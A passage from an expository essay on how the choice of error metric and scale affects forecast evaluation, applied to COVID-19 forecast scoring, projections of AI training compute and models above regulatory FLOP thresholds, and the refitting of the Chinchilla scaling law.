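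### Large countries, peaks and upswings

On the original scale, average scores closely followed the number of cases or deaths in each location, so the countries with the highest counts dominated the results. Logarithms spread the scores much more evenly, with a slight tendency towards higher scores where incidence was very low. The supplement to *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* has the averages for cases and deaths:

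| | Mean count | Mean WIS, original scale | Standard deviation of WIS, original scale | Mean WIS, log scale | Standard deviation of WIS, log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 61,979 | 15,840 | 53,117 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Deaths | 220 | 31 | 65 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Averaging the case and death scores on the original scale would in effect rank models on cases alone, because deaths would contribute 0.2% of the total, compared with 46% on the log scale. Case scores also vary far more relative to their mean on the original scale, where the standard deviation is more than three times the mean. If all forecasts were independent, estimating a model's average case score with the same relative precision would take roughly ten times as many forecasts on the original scale as on the log scale.

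The scale also determines which phase of an epidemic affects a model's score most. For example, a model might forecast no change at 1,000 cases a week, just before cases double. Months later, it might forecast a further rise to 150,000 when cases have already started to fall.

| Miss | Forecast | Outcome | Absolute error | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed upswing | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.69 |
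| Overshot peak | 150,000 | 80,000 | 70,000 | 0.63 |

On the original scale, the penalty for overshooting the peak is 70 times as large as the penalty for missing the upswing, but on the log scale it is slightly the smaller of the two.

Bosse and colleagues found this pattern in the ensemble's two-week forecasts for Germany. Forecasts that kept rising around the peak of May 2022 contributed heavily to the score on the original scale and much less on the log scale. In July 2021, and to a lesser extent in July 2022, the ensemble missed an upswing while numbers were still low, which added little to the score on the original scale and far more on the log scale. Over the whole dataset, the log scale penalised overshooting and missed upswings more equally, with somewhat higher penalties for forecasts that were too low.

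### How the ranking changed

For any single outcome, the seven models mostly ranked in the same order on both scales. The order changed noticeably only when Bosse and colleagues averaged scores over dates and locations. Most of the change therefore came from how much weight each scale gives large outcomes relative to small ones.

The Hub ensemble ranked first on both scales. Among the case forecasts, the model ILM-EKF and the baseline moved most. ILM-EKF did better on the log scale because it had often overshot, which the log scale penalizes less. The baseline did worse because its forecasts often gave substantial probability to zero cases. With 1 added to each count, an interval from 0 to 200 has a width of 5.3 on the log scale, while one from 50 to 200 has a width of only 1.4, so the baseline was penalized heavily for its wide intervals. Part of its fall therefore came from how Bosse and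 colleagues handled zeros. They suggest adding 10 instead of 1 to limit this effect, which would reduce the first width to 3.0.

The two scales also agreed less about the models' overall performance on forecasts further ahead. Held and Meyer (2018), in *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data*, found a similar pattern with different metrics. They forecast influenza-like illness in Switzerland and scored the forecasts by RMSE and by two scores that assess the whole predicted distribution. One week ahead, over 213 weeks, the hhh4 model was best or tied for best on all three. At up to 30 weeks ahead, the glarma model had a lower RMSE than a simple average of past seasons (5,558 against 6,527). But the simple average was best on both distribution scores, and glarma did badly on one of them because its forecasts were far too uncertain. The long-range test covered only four seasons, so the reversal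 is weak evidence about which model is better.

### Choosing the scale by the decision

A hospital that prepares 1,000 beds for 2,000 patients is 1,000 beds short, while one that prepares 10 beds for 20 patients is 10 short. The log error is the same, but a health ministry with spare beds to distribute should care far more about the first hospital. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* similarly defends scoring on the original scale because it directs attention to the situations that matter most for public health.

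The decision can also determine which quantity to forecast. *Predictive Modeling for Public Health* (Ray, 2021) gives the example of an agency that must distribute a limited supply of oxygen so that as few hospital patients as possible go without. Forecasts of weekly cases are not directly relevant to that choice, however well they score on either scale.

Plain absolute error may be the wrong metric even for a count of beds. If a missing bed does four times as much harm as an unused one, the best number to prepare is the 80% quantile of demand. The 80% term of the WIS penalizes underprediction four times as heavily as overprediction, so a planner in this position could score models on that quantile alone, in beds, and ignore the other 22 quantiles.

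Other decisions depend on growth. An official who wants early warning needs to know that infections have started to double while they are still few, and a score dominated by peaks gives almost no credit for predicting this. Bosse and colleagues therefore recommend the log scale as a complement to the original one. They made no assumptions about what policymakers want, and suggest users could combine scores from several scales with explicit weights. The constant added before taking logarithms already works a little like such a weight. In their data, the smallest locations counted most when the constant was 0.001, and a very large constant gave results similar to those on the original scale.

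Bosse's doctoral thesis, *Navigating Uncertainty* (2024), likewise argues that evaluators should find metrics that capture what forecast users care about. This is better guidance than a general rule for or against logarithms, but someone has to name the user, because two users with different decisions can reasonably rank the same models differently.

### From many epidemics to one technology

Suppose a forecaster gets the continuous growth rate of an exponentially growing quantity, whether in epidemiology or technology, wrong by 0.2 a year. After five years, overestimating the rate produces an absolute error $e^{1}\approx2.7$ times as large as underestimating it would, while the log errors are equal in size.

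In AI forecasting too, the choice of scale depends on the decision the forecast is for. Absolute error matters to a company that has to build power stations for data centres, because a shortfall of one gigawatt costs about the same whether demand is 5 or 50 gigawatts. Someone who wants to know when a quantity will cross a threshold can convert the log error into time. If the quantity doubles every year, a forecast that is too high by a factor of two puts the crossing about one year too early, whatever the threshold.

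AI trend forecasts can be checked against far fewer outcomes than the Hub's forecasts. With 32 locations and 92 weeks, the Hub could supply up to 2,944 outcomes for cases and as many for deaths at each forecast distance, before anomalies were removed. Neighbouring countries often shared the same wave, so there were fewer independent tests than that, but still far more than one series can provide. A technology measured once a year would have added one or two outcomes in the same period. Epidemic forecasters also learned within four weeks whether they had been right, and could then revise their models. Bosse's thesis notes that even in epidemiology, there is little evidence of a model's past accuracy at the start of a new outbreak, when decision-makers most need it.

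Estimating $\beta$ from a single series is also hard. Bosse and colleagues could compare errors in large and small countries in the same week. But in a series that has grown throughout, the large values are all recent, so errors that grow with size look the same as errors that grow because the trend has changed.

Epidemics also changed direction repeatedly during the study, so Bosse and colleagues could observe forecasts both missing upswings and overshooting peaks. A technology series that has only risen has no peaks. Forecasters can use its past errors to see whether a model was too slow to predict growth, on either scale, but not to measure directly how far the model would overshoot if growth stopped.

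## Training compute projected from a line on a log scale

Forecasters usually extend training compute with a straight line on a log scale. They take the logarithm of each model's FLOP and use ordinary least squares to choose the line's level $a$ and slope $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i\big(\log C_i-a-b\,t_i\big)^2,$$

where $C_i$ is a model's training compute and $t_i$ its publication date in years. The error metric is therefore squared log error, and with natural logarithms the doubling time is $(\ln 2)/b$ years.

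Published doubling times for training compute over periods since 2012 run from about 3 months to more than two years. The studies differ in which models and years they include, how they treat outliers and where they put breaks in the trend. They all fit their lines with the same error metric, so the metric can't explain the range. It starts to matter when someone converts the line back into FLOP.

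### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. The trend line was fitted to 15 systems. To be included, a result had to be relatively well known, use a lot of compute for its time and come with enough information to estimate that compute. OpenAI left out some recent results that used only modest compute and listed them in an appendix. Excluding them makes sense for a trend in the largest runs, but OpenAI didn't define "a lot of compute for its time" numerically, so nobody else could reconstruct the sample exactly. An addendum extended the data back to 1959 and split the trend at 2012, with compute doubling about every two years before then.

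OpenAI wrote that it would be a mistake to be confident that training compute would not keep doubling every 3.4 months in the short term, but the trend stopped almost immediately. Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used in the largest training run less than doubled between 2018 and 2021. If the trend had continued, it would have doubled more than ten times in those three years, growing by a factor of about 1,500.

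### Outliers and breaks in the 2022 estimates

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 milestone models from 1952 to 2022. Each model had to advance the state of the art and be notable in some way, such as having more than 1,000 citations. The selection was subjective for models from 2020 onward because they had had little time to collect citations.

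"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" identifies outliers with a Z-score, the number of standard deviations between a model's log compute and the average for models published around the same time. The researchers dropped models more than 2 standard deviations below the average. Among models published from late 2015 on, they put those at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average into a separate "large-scale" group, which began with the Go-playing system AlphaGo. They chose both thresholds to reproduce the outliers they had first picked by eye.

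A threshold of 0.76 is low. In one version of the analysis, it put 20 of the 83 models from 2016 to 2022 (24%) in the large-scale group. In a single normal distribution, 22% of values would be more than 0.76 standard deviations above the mean, so the size of the group is no evidence of a separate trend. The better argument for a separate trend is that companies had begun to spend far more on a few projects. Sevilla and colleagues said they were not confident in the distinction.

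They put the main break at 2010, and moving it to 2012 hardly changed the results. Compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and every 5.6 months afterwards. To find out why OpenAI's figure was so much faster, they refitted their own data to OpenAI's period and to the years after it. The table gives the doubling times in months:

| Models | September 2012 to December 2017 | December 2017 to February 2022 | Both periods together |
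|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Regular-scale | 4.5 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Large-scale (from September 2015) | 3.0 | 8.7 | 10.7 |

When Sevilla and colleagues included all models from OpenAI's period, they got a doubling time close to OpenAI's 3.4 months, so their broader sample was not the main reason the two estimates differed. In every row, the doubling time for the whole period is longer than in either half. This can happen because each half has its own fitted line, and the lines do not meet. For all models, the first line ends at about $10^{21}$ FLOP and the second starts at about $5\times10^{19}$, a twentieth of that. A forecaster who puts a break there gets faster growth on both sides of it, but the later growth starts from a lower level.

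A few very large models near the end of 2017 cause much of this. Sevilla and colleagues also fitted a line to only the record-setting models, those that used more compute than any earlier model. They advised against relying on such fits because outliers are likely to dominate them. Their table for 2016 to 2022 gives a doubling time of 8.5 months with AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero and 7.5 months without them, although their text gives the first figure as a year. Dropping the two models increased the number of records from seven to nine, because several later models had not exceeded AlphaGo Zero's compute.

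Later data support the estimate for all models since 2010. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, a 2024 update with many newer models, recommended a baseline forecast of 4 to 5 times growth a year, or a doubling every five to six months. The slower growth of the large-scale group did not last. The fitted line for records reached about $10^{24}$ FLOP in early 2022, and Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, used about $5\times10^{26}$. That is nine doublings in roughly three and a half years, or one every four to five months. Sevilla and colleagues had warned that the slowdown might be noise because it was based on fewer than 20 models.

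### A future break and the current growth rate

In *Projecting compute trends* (2022), Epoch AI extended the line fitted to the years after 2010 but assumed that growth would eventually slow to the pace of Moore's law, doubling about every 20 months. Because the data could not show when growth would slow, Epoch AI used hardware costs to weight three scenarios: fast growth lasting about 8 more years (75%), 12 years (20%) or 18 years (5%). It then simulated 10,000 paths and reported the median at each date, as a projection of past trends and not a prediction.

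For the largest model of 2025, the median projection was $10^{25.9}$ FLOP, with a range from $10^{25.33}$ to $10^{26.14}$. Grok 4 used about $10^{26.7}$ FLOP, 3.6 times the top of the range. One model is a weak test, but the range was bound to be too narrow for a single model because it left out the scatter of individual models around the trend. The simulated paths varied in growth rate and in the date of the slowdown, which covered uncertainty about the trend itself, but they all started from the same 2022 value and grew smoothly.

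Later estimates use simpler rules for choosing models. To study what drives growth at the frontier, Epoch AI took the models released since 2018 that ranked among the ten largest by training compute at release, leaving out fine-tuned versions of existing models. A log-linear fit to these 63 models showed that training compute grew by a factor of 4.17 a year, with an 80% interval from 3.74 to 4.62. Using the top 5 or top 15 instead made no statistically significant difference to the slope, and starting years from 2017 to 2019 gave very similar results.

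The top-N rule is more practical than a Z-score threshold chosen by eye because anyone can apply it to next year's models without a new judgement. The check also suggests that the number of models counted as frontier has little effect on the growth rate, but it does affect the level of the line, which is lower when fitted to the top 15 than to the top 5. Anyone forecasting the single largest run therefore has to add back the gap between the line and that run.

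Part of this growth cannot continue for long. Training time grew by a factor of 1.53 a year. At that rate, a 100-day run would grow in a little over two years to nine months, which Epoch AI elsewhere treats as an approximate upper limit. If training time stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 4.17 to about 2.7 times a year.

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* estimated, as of September 2025, that the training compute of notable models had grown 4.4 times a year since 2010. The latest figure, from July 2026, is about 5 times a year since 2020 for frontier language models, with a 90% interval from 4 to 6. Epoch AI does not claim that this rate applies to other kinds of models. Over eight years, growth of 6 times a year leads to 26 times as much compute as growth of 4 times a year. Projections based on OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months and the 5.7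 months that Sevilla and colleagues found differ by a factor of about 2,700 over the same period.

### From log FLOP back to FLOP

A line fitted by least squares on the log scale estimates the mean of $\log C$. If the errors are normal, and so symmetric, exponentiating the line gives the median of $C$. A forecaster scored by squared error in FLOP needs the mean of $C$ instead. One scored by percentage error needs the weighted median from the first section, in which each outcome has weight $1/C$.

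Let $x=\log C$ be normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, in natural logarithms. Both conversions follow from multiplying the normal density by $e^{kx}$ and completing the square in the exponent:

$$kx-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2s^2}=-\frac{(x-\mu-ks^2)^2}{2s^2}+k\mu+\tfrac12k^2s^2 .$$

The result is again a normal curve, with its centre moved by $ks^2$ and its total area multiplied by $e^{k\mu+k^2s^2/2}$.

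When $k=1$, the area is the average of $e^x=C$, so the mean is $e^{\mu+s^2/2}$, or $e^{s^2/2}$ times the median. Percentage error weights each outcome by $1/C=e^{-x}$, so $k=-1$. This moves the centre down to $\mu-s^2$, so the best forecast is $e^{-s^2}$ times the median.

How large $s^2$ becomes depends on how errors accumulate. If each model scatters independently around a fixed line, $s^2$ is the same at every distance, apart from uncertainty about the line itself. But if every year brings a lasting shock to the level of compute, the logarithm follows a random walk and its variance grows with time. Suppose the yearly shocks are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, so that a typical shock raises or lowers compute by a factor of about 1.65. After $h$ years, $s^2=0.25h$, and the forecasts compare with the median as follows:

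| Years ahead | $s^2$ | Mean ÷ median | Percentage-error forecast ÷ median | Mean ÷ percentage-error forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.13 | 0.78 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 0.61 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.65 | 0.37 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.72 | 0.135 | 20 |

Two forecasters who agree on the trend line and the size of the shocks can still differ by a factor of 20 in their compute projections after eight years, because one minimises squared error and the other percentage error. That is nearly as large as the 26-fold gap between projections that assume fourfold and sixfold annual growth. If compute grows fivefold each year, it rises 20-fold in just under two years, so the two forecasters would disagree by only about that much on when compute reaches a given level.

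### Duan's correction and short series

The factor $e^{s^2/2}$ requires normal errors. In 1983 the statistician Naihua Duan proposed a correction that does not, known as the smearing estimate. The forecaster exponentiates each residual $e_i$ (the gap between an observed logarithm and the fitted line), averages the results and multiplies the exponentiated line by that average:

$$\text{estimated mean of } C(t)=e^{a+bt}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{e_i}.$$

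Multiplying the line's projection by the average exponentiated residual works if future errors come from the same distribution as past ones, whatever its shape. But large positive residuals have a great influence on that average. Suppose five models have residuals of −0.6, −0.4, −0.3, −0.2 and 1.5. The exponentiated residuals average 1.45, so the estimated mean is 45% above the line, and the last model accounts for 62% of the sum.

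If the forecaster drops that model as an outlier and keeps the slope fixed, the line falls by 31%, the correction shrinks to 1.01, and the estimated mean falls by 52%. Removing a model like AlphaGo Zero therefore affects a forecast of the mean more than a forecast of the median.

Duan's correction also covers only the scatter around the past line. With a random walk, a forecaster would have to apply it to the yearly changes and compound the result. In the example above, the yearly correction is $e^{0.125}=1.133$, which compounds to 2.72 over eight years. If a short series produced an estimate of 1.2 instead, the compounded correction would be 4.3.

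There is a deeper problem with estimating the mean from few observations. So far, the forecaster has known $s^2$. With normal errors, a forecaster who has to estimate it should, under the standard approach, replace the normal distribution for $\log C$ with a Student t distribution, which gives extreme values more probability because the true variance may be larger than the estimate. Far from the centre, the density of a Student t distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom falls like $|x|^{-(\nu+1)}$, while $C=e^x$ grows exponentially. The exponential eventually wins for any $\nu$, so

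$$\mathbb E[C]=\int e^x f_\nu(x)\,dx=\infty .$$

More data raise $\nu$ and push the values that make the mean infinite further into the tail, but the mean stays infinite for any finite sample. The same argument in the lower tail shows that every positive forecast has an infinite expected percentage error, so a forecast of zero has the lowest expected error, at 100%. The median is unaffected because the Student t distribution is symmetric around the same centre.

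Chips, electricity and money all limit compute, so its expected value is finite. That value depends on where the forecaster sets the limit, which she cannot determine from a short series. Suppose the growth rate is known and she has estimated the standard deviation of 0.5 from eight yearly changes, which gives eight degrees of freedom. The mean after eight years is about 4.4 times the median if she rules out any outcome more than 1,000 times the median, and about 12 times if she allows outcomes up to a million times the median.

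### The largest run and the total

The median is the right forecast for the typical size of the biggest training run in 2030, and the exponentiated line gives it if the line was fitted to the largest runs. Forecasting the chips or electricity needed for all training runs requires the mean, because the total is a sum across models, and means can be added this way but medians can't.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) puts the total training compute of 2023's notable models at $1.35\times10^{26}$ FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts 44 notable models from that year with known compute. If both figures describe roughly the same models, the mean was about $3\times10^{24}$ FLOP, more than three times the median. The median was below $10^{24}$ FLOP, since only 11 models passed that level during the year. Multiplying the median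 by 44 would therefore give a total below $4.4\times10^{25}$ FLOP, less than Google's Gemini Ultra alone used.

Epoch AI avoided this mistake when it checked whether its projections were physically plausible. It added up the projected FLOP of all models in each year and converted the total into chips and power. In the median scenario, the total was about five times the compute of the largest run, and training needed around 50 gigawatts in 2030. An earlier version of the projections needed more power than seemed feasible, so Epoch AI cut the assumed cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 from about $300 billion to $200 billion.

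Scatter between models largely averages out in a total, but uncertainty about the trend affects all models at once. In Epoch AI's aggressive scenario, which Epoch calls plausible but unlikely, training needs about 700 gigawatts in 2030. If that scenario had a probability of 10%, it would add 70 gigawatts to expected demand, more than the total in the median scenario. Whether the probability was 10% or 1% would therefore matter a great deal to a utility planning for expected demand, although the change would hardly move the median.

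### Forecasts of models above 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP

Regulators have used fixed compute thresholds to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU AI Act uses $10^{25}$ FLOP, and the AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, used $10^{26}$. Forecasting how many models will exceed a threshold requires the probability of exceeding it, not the mean or median of compute, and that probability is the same on a linear or log scale.

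Kumar and Manning forecast the total compute available for AI and then divided it among models. For the growth rate, they averaged a historical figure of 6.3 times a year with a forecast of 3.4, giving the forecast three times as much weight, which yields 4.125. The choice of scale has a small effect here, because averaging the logarithms of the two rates with the same weights gives 3.97. Over four years, growth at 4.125 times a year produces 17% more compute than growth at 3.97.

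They assigned 30% to 40% of this compute to training released models. They split that portion by model size using another straight line on log scales, fitted to data from 2017 to 2023. Under this fit, models within a factor of ten of the largest get about 90% of the training compute. The largest model gets between 5% and 50%. A smaller share for the largest model means more models in total, because the same compute goes into smaller runs. When estimating past shares, they removed the AlphaGo models as outliers and also set aside 2018.

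A thousand simulations gave these cumulative counts, with medians and 90% intervals:

| End of year | Above $10^{25}$ FLOP | Above $10^{26}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The counts are also uncertain, so the best forecast of a count depends on the error metric. The interval for $10^{25}$ FLOP in 2028 extends further above the median of 165 than below it. Treating the distribution as log-normal gives an $s$ of about 0.33, a mean of about 174 and a best forecast under percentage error of about 148. Changing the metric therefore moves the forecast by about 10% or less from the median.

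Changing the assumptions can move Kumar and Manning's median much further. It becomes 150 if the faster historical growth rate gets a weight of 10% and 195 if it gets 50%. It becomes 137 if they draw the largest model's share uniformly from its range, and 359 if they give smaller models a much larger part of the compute. They tried the last change because their database misses many smaller models, and they warn that their medians are likely to be too low for the same reason. The published intervals don't include this source of error.

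They tested the method on 2020–2023, and the 90% intervals contained every observed count. They had fitted the method to data from the same years, so this is weaker evidence for the forecast than they suggest when they call it considerable. Epoch AI tested its own method on held-out data, fitting it to models up to a cutoff date and predicting the number of new models in 2024. The predictions were off by an average of 5 models across four thresholds when the cutoff was two years earlier, and by 8.5 when it was five years earlier.

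This is an average absolute error in raw counts, so it can obscure large relative errors at the highest thresholds. In Kumar and Manning's data, 25 models passed $10^{23}$ FLOP in 2023 and 4 passed $10^{25}$, the threshold in the EU AI Act. An error of 5 models would be 20% of the first count and 125% of the second.

For $10^{26}$ FLOP, Epoch AI projected about 30 models by the start of 2027 and 80 by the start of 2028, compared with Kumar and Manning's medians of 24 and 47. By 2030, it projected 61 in its conservative scenario, 235 in the median one and 528 in the aggressive one. One reason for the wide range is the choice of curve for the total number of notable models released each year. A straight line in the original units fits 2010–2024 slightly better than an exponential and gives 68 models in 2030, while the exponential gives 162. With data from 2000 onward, the exponential fits better.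 Epoch AI used the exponential for its median scenario, partly because the number of AI publications has also grown exponentially, and the straight line for its conservative one.

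## The Chinchilla scaling law and its refitting

A scaling law is a curve that relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it. Forecasters use scaling laws to turn projections of training compute into forecasts of model performance. Developers fit these curves to many small training runs and extrapolate them to large runs they can afford only once. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues fitted the best-known scaling law to over 400 language models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), then trained a model called Chinchilla to test their predictions.

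A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its training loss $L$ is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-2}$, or about 14%. The Chinchilla scaling law is

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The constant $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

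The word "loss" has two meanings here. The training loss is the quantity the curve predicts. The fitting loss is the error metric the forecaster minimises to find $E$, $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

### Huber loss with a very small threshold

For the fit, Hoffmann and colleagues used Huber loss, the compromise between squared and absolute error. For an error $z$ and a threshold $\delta$, it is

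$$H_\delta(z)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12 z^2 & \text{if } |z|\le\delta,\\[2pt] \delta\,\big(|z|-\tfrac12\delta\big) & \text{if } |z|>\delta.\end{cases}$$

Every run with an error above the threshold has the same influence on the fitted curve, so with a threshold below 1%, a 50% error has no more influence than a 1% error.

They applied Huber loss to log errors with $\delta=0.001$, so only misses below about 0.1% count as small. Most misses are probably larger. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the same formula to other models, and its average Huber loss on the fitted runs implies an average miss of just over 0.8%. With such a low threshold, Huber loss is almost the same as absolute log error, so the curve follows the median of the runs.

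Taking logarithms matters less here than it did for training compute. The Chinchilla chart shows training losses on a scale from 2 to 5, so under absolute error, taking logarithms changes the relative weight of two runs by at most a factor of 2.5.

The low threshold matters because the errors were larger in the smaller runs, those below about $10^{21}$ FLOP. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) explains why errors at either end of the fitted range distort an extrapolation most. Suppose $E$ is known, so that $\log(L-E)$ is a straight line against the logarithm of scale. A forecaster fits the line by least squares to five equally spaced sizes and forecasts two steps beyond the largest. If the largest run is 5% too high, the forecast rises by 5%. The same error in the middle run raises it by 1%, and in the smallest run lowers it by 3%. A few inaccurate small runs can therefore tilt the whole curve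 under squared error, and Huber loss limits their influence.

Hoffmann and colleagues reported that larger thresholds made the curve fit the small runs too closely and predict larger held-out runs poorly. Smaller thresholds made no difference, which is expected if most errors were already above 0.001.

### Tokens per parameter

The main use of the formula is to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more data. Training takes about $C=6ND$ FLOP. Minimising $L$ for a fixed $C$ gives the condition

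$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}}=\frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}},$$

which means that a 1% increase in parameters would reduce the loss by as much as a 1% increase in tokens. Combining this with $ND=C/6$ gives the best ratio of tokens to parameters:

$$\frac{D}{N}=\left(\frac{\beta B}{\alpha A}\right)^{\frac{2}{\alpha+\beta}}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha-\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}.$$

If the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, the best ratio of training tokens to parameters is the same for every compute budget. If $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, the ratio rises with compute. The recommendation for a very large budget therefore depends on a small difference between two fitted exponents.

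Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated the best allocation by two methods that did not use this formula. The first took the lowest loss reached at each level of compute, and the second compared models of different sizes at nine fixed compute budgets. The best model size grew as $C^{0.50}$ by the first method and $C^{0.49}$ by the second, so parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. The formula gave $C^{0.46}$, which puts more of the extra compute into data. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter.

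### The refit from a published chart

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the data from a chart in the original paper. They saved the chart in a vector format, which stores every point as a separate object. Each point's position gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the training loss. The colour scale had 256 shades, so they could recover losses only to within about 0.01.

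They recovered 245 runs, dropped five that had very few tokens per parameter and unusually high losses, and fitted the same formula with the same Huber loss and threshold. The table compares their fit with the original, both as published and with the extra digits they found in comments in the original paper's source file. The last two rows come from the formula for $D/N$. The first of the two uses the compute budget of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model whose budget Chinchilla matched.

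| | Original, as published | Original, unrounded | Refit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| $A$ | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| $\alpha$ | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| $B$ | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.43 (1,293.23) |
| $\beta$ | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |
| Tokens per parameter at $5.76\times10^{23}$ FLOP | 93 | 59 | 18 |
| Tokens per parameter at $10^{26}$ FLOP | 153 | 93 | 16 |

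At $10^{26}$ FLOP, the unrounded original fit gives an optimal model size of about 420 billion parameters, trained on 39 trillion tokens, while the refit gives about 1 trillion parameters and 16 trillion tokens. For Gopher's budget, the refit gives 72 billion parameters, very close to Chinchilla's actual size, while the unrounded original gives 40 billion.

The two curves give nearly the same predictions in the middle of the data. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the unrounded original predicts a training loss of 2.531 and the refit predicts 2.530. But for a model with 1 trillion parameters and 16.7 trillion tokens, the original predicts 1.80 and the refit predicts 1.88.

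Besiroglu and colleagues found that rounding $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28 caused most of the published curve's poor fit. The rounding makes the data term about 13% too large at 100 billion tokens. But the unrounded curve still fitted significantly worse than their own.

The original confidence intervals were also far too narrow. For the exponent $a=\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$, which determines how fast the best model size grows with compute, Hoffmann and colleagues gave an 80% interval from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated $a$ at 0.513, with an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, and calculated that an interval as narrow as the original would have required around 600,000 training runs. Even their own fit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at budgets of $10^{26}$ FLOP or more.

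The choice of data also mattered, even with a robust fitting loss. When Besiroglu and colleagues put the five dropped runs back, $\beta$ rose from 0.366 to 0.452, slightly more than the difference between the unrounded original estimate and the refit. Their main conclusions about the original fit did not change.

### Why the optimiser stopped early

After the first version of the replication appeared, Hoffmann's team confirmed that they had mistakenly averaged the Huber losses over the runs instead of summing them. Dividing a function by a constant doesn't move its minimum, but an optimiser stops when its progress falls below a set tolerance. Averaging reduced the measured progress, so the optimiser stopped too early.

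Suppose 400 runs each miss the curve by 1%. The Huber loss of each is $0.001\times(0.01-0.0005)=9.5\times10^{-6}$, so the sum is 0.0038 and the average is $9.5\times10^{-6}$. A step that reduces the loss by 5% lowers the sum by $1.9\times10^{-4}$ but the average by less than $5\times10^{-7}$. An optimiser that stops when a step lowers the loss by less than $10^{-6}$ would continue if it were minimising the sum but stop if it were minimising the average.

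The same fault explains the narrow intervals. Hoffmann and colleagues had calculated them by refitting the curve to random samples of the runs. Each refit stopped close to where it started, so the refits gave similar results whichever runs were sampled.

The low threshold contributed to the problem by making the loss smaller. For a 1% miss, half the squared error would be $5\times10^{-5}$, about five times the Huber loss. But too loose a tolerance is a numerical fault, and an optimiser with a suitable tolerance would have found the minimum of the same metric.

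Hoffmann and colleagues had a different explanation for why the formula recommended smaller models than their other two methods. They thought Huber loss discounted the small runs as outliers, so the fit followed the large ones, where the best model size seemed to grow more slowly. The gap would then have been a real effect of the metric. But Besiroglu and colleagues used the same metric and got an exponent of 0.513, consistent with the other two methods, so Huber loss probably caused little of the gap. Their data covered only part of the original runs, so the earlier explanation could still be partly right. The fault also weakens the evidence for a threshold of 0.001, because Hoffmann and colleagues may have compared thresholds using fits that had stopped early.

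The effect of using the wrong ratio looks much larger when measured in compute than in loss. If the refitted curve is right, a developer who uses $10^{26}$ FLOP at the ratio from the original, unrounded fit gets a training loss of 1.883 instead of 1.880, which is 0.2% higher, but the best allocation would reach 1.883 with about 23% less compute.

### Changing the fitting loss on the same data

The refit changed the optimiser but kept the metric, so it does not show how the metric affects the fit. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) tests this by fitting the same runs with Huber loss on log errors, Huber loss on the original scale, MSE and MAE. It repeats the comparison on three datasets: the recovered Chinchilla runs, another team's models of up to 901 million parameters, and the paper's own models of up to 1 billion.

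The fitting loss changed the results less than many other choices tested, but the recommended model sizes for a given budget still covered a wide range. The differences between fitting losses varied across datasets, so a forecaster cannot correct for the choice with a standard adjustment.

Several decisions about the training runs had clearer effects. When Li and colleagues fitted the curve only to runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the estimated optimum was below 18 for budgets above $10^{22}$ FLOP. When they used only runs with at least 22, the estimated optimum was above 22. The results also depended heavily on whether they separately tuned each model's learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each training step. Only 28 of the 51 scaling papers in their survey described how they fitted the curve, so readers often cannot tell which metric produced a published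 exponent.

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* fitted the Chinchilla formula to the same runs with Huber loss and with MSE, then tested both curves on held-out runs that used up to 1,024 times as much compute. On one set of held-out runs, the average Huber loss implies an error of about 9% for the Huber fit and 11% for the MSE fit. On another set, both errors were about 10%. Adding more varied training runs to the Huber fit raised its error on the first set to about 12%, a larger increase than switching to MSE caused.

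This comparison slightly overstates the case for Huber loss, because the Huber curve was fitted to minimise the same metric used in the test. The two fits also used different optimisers, so even the two-point gap may not come from the choice of metric.

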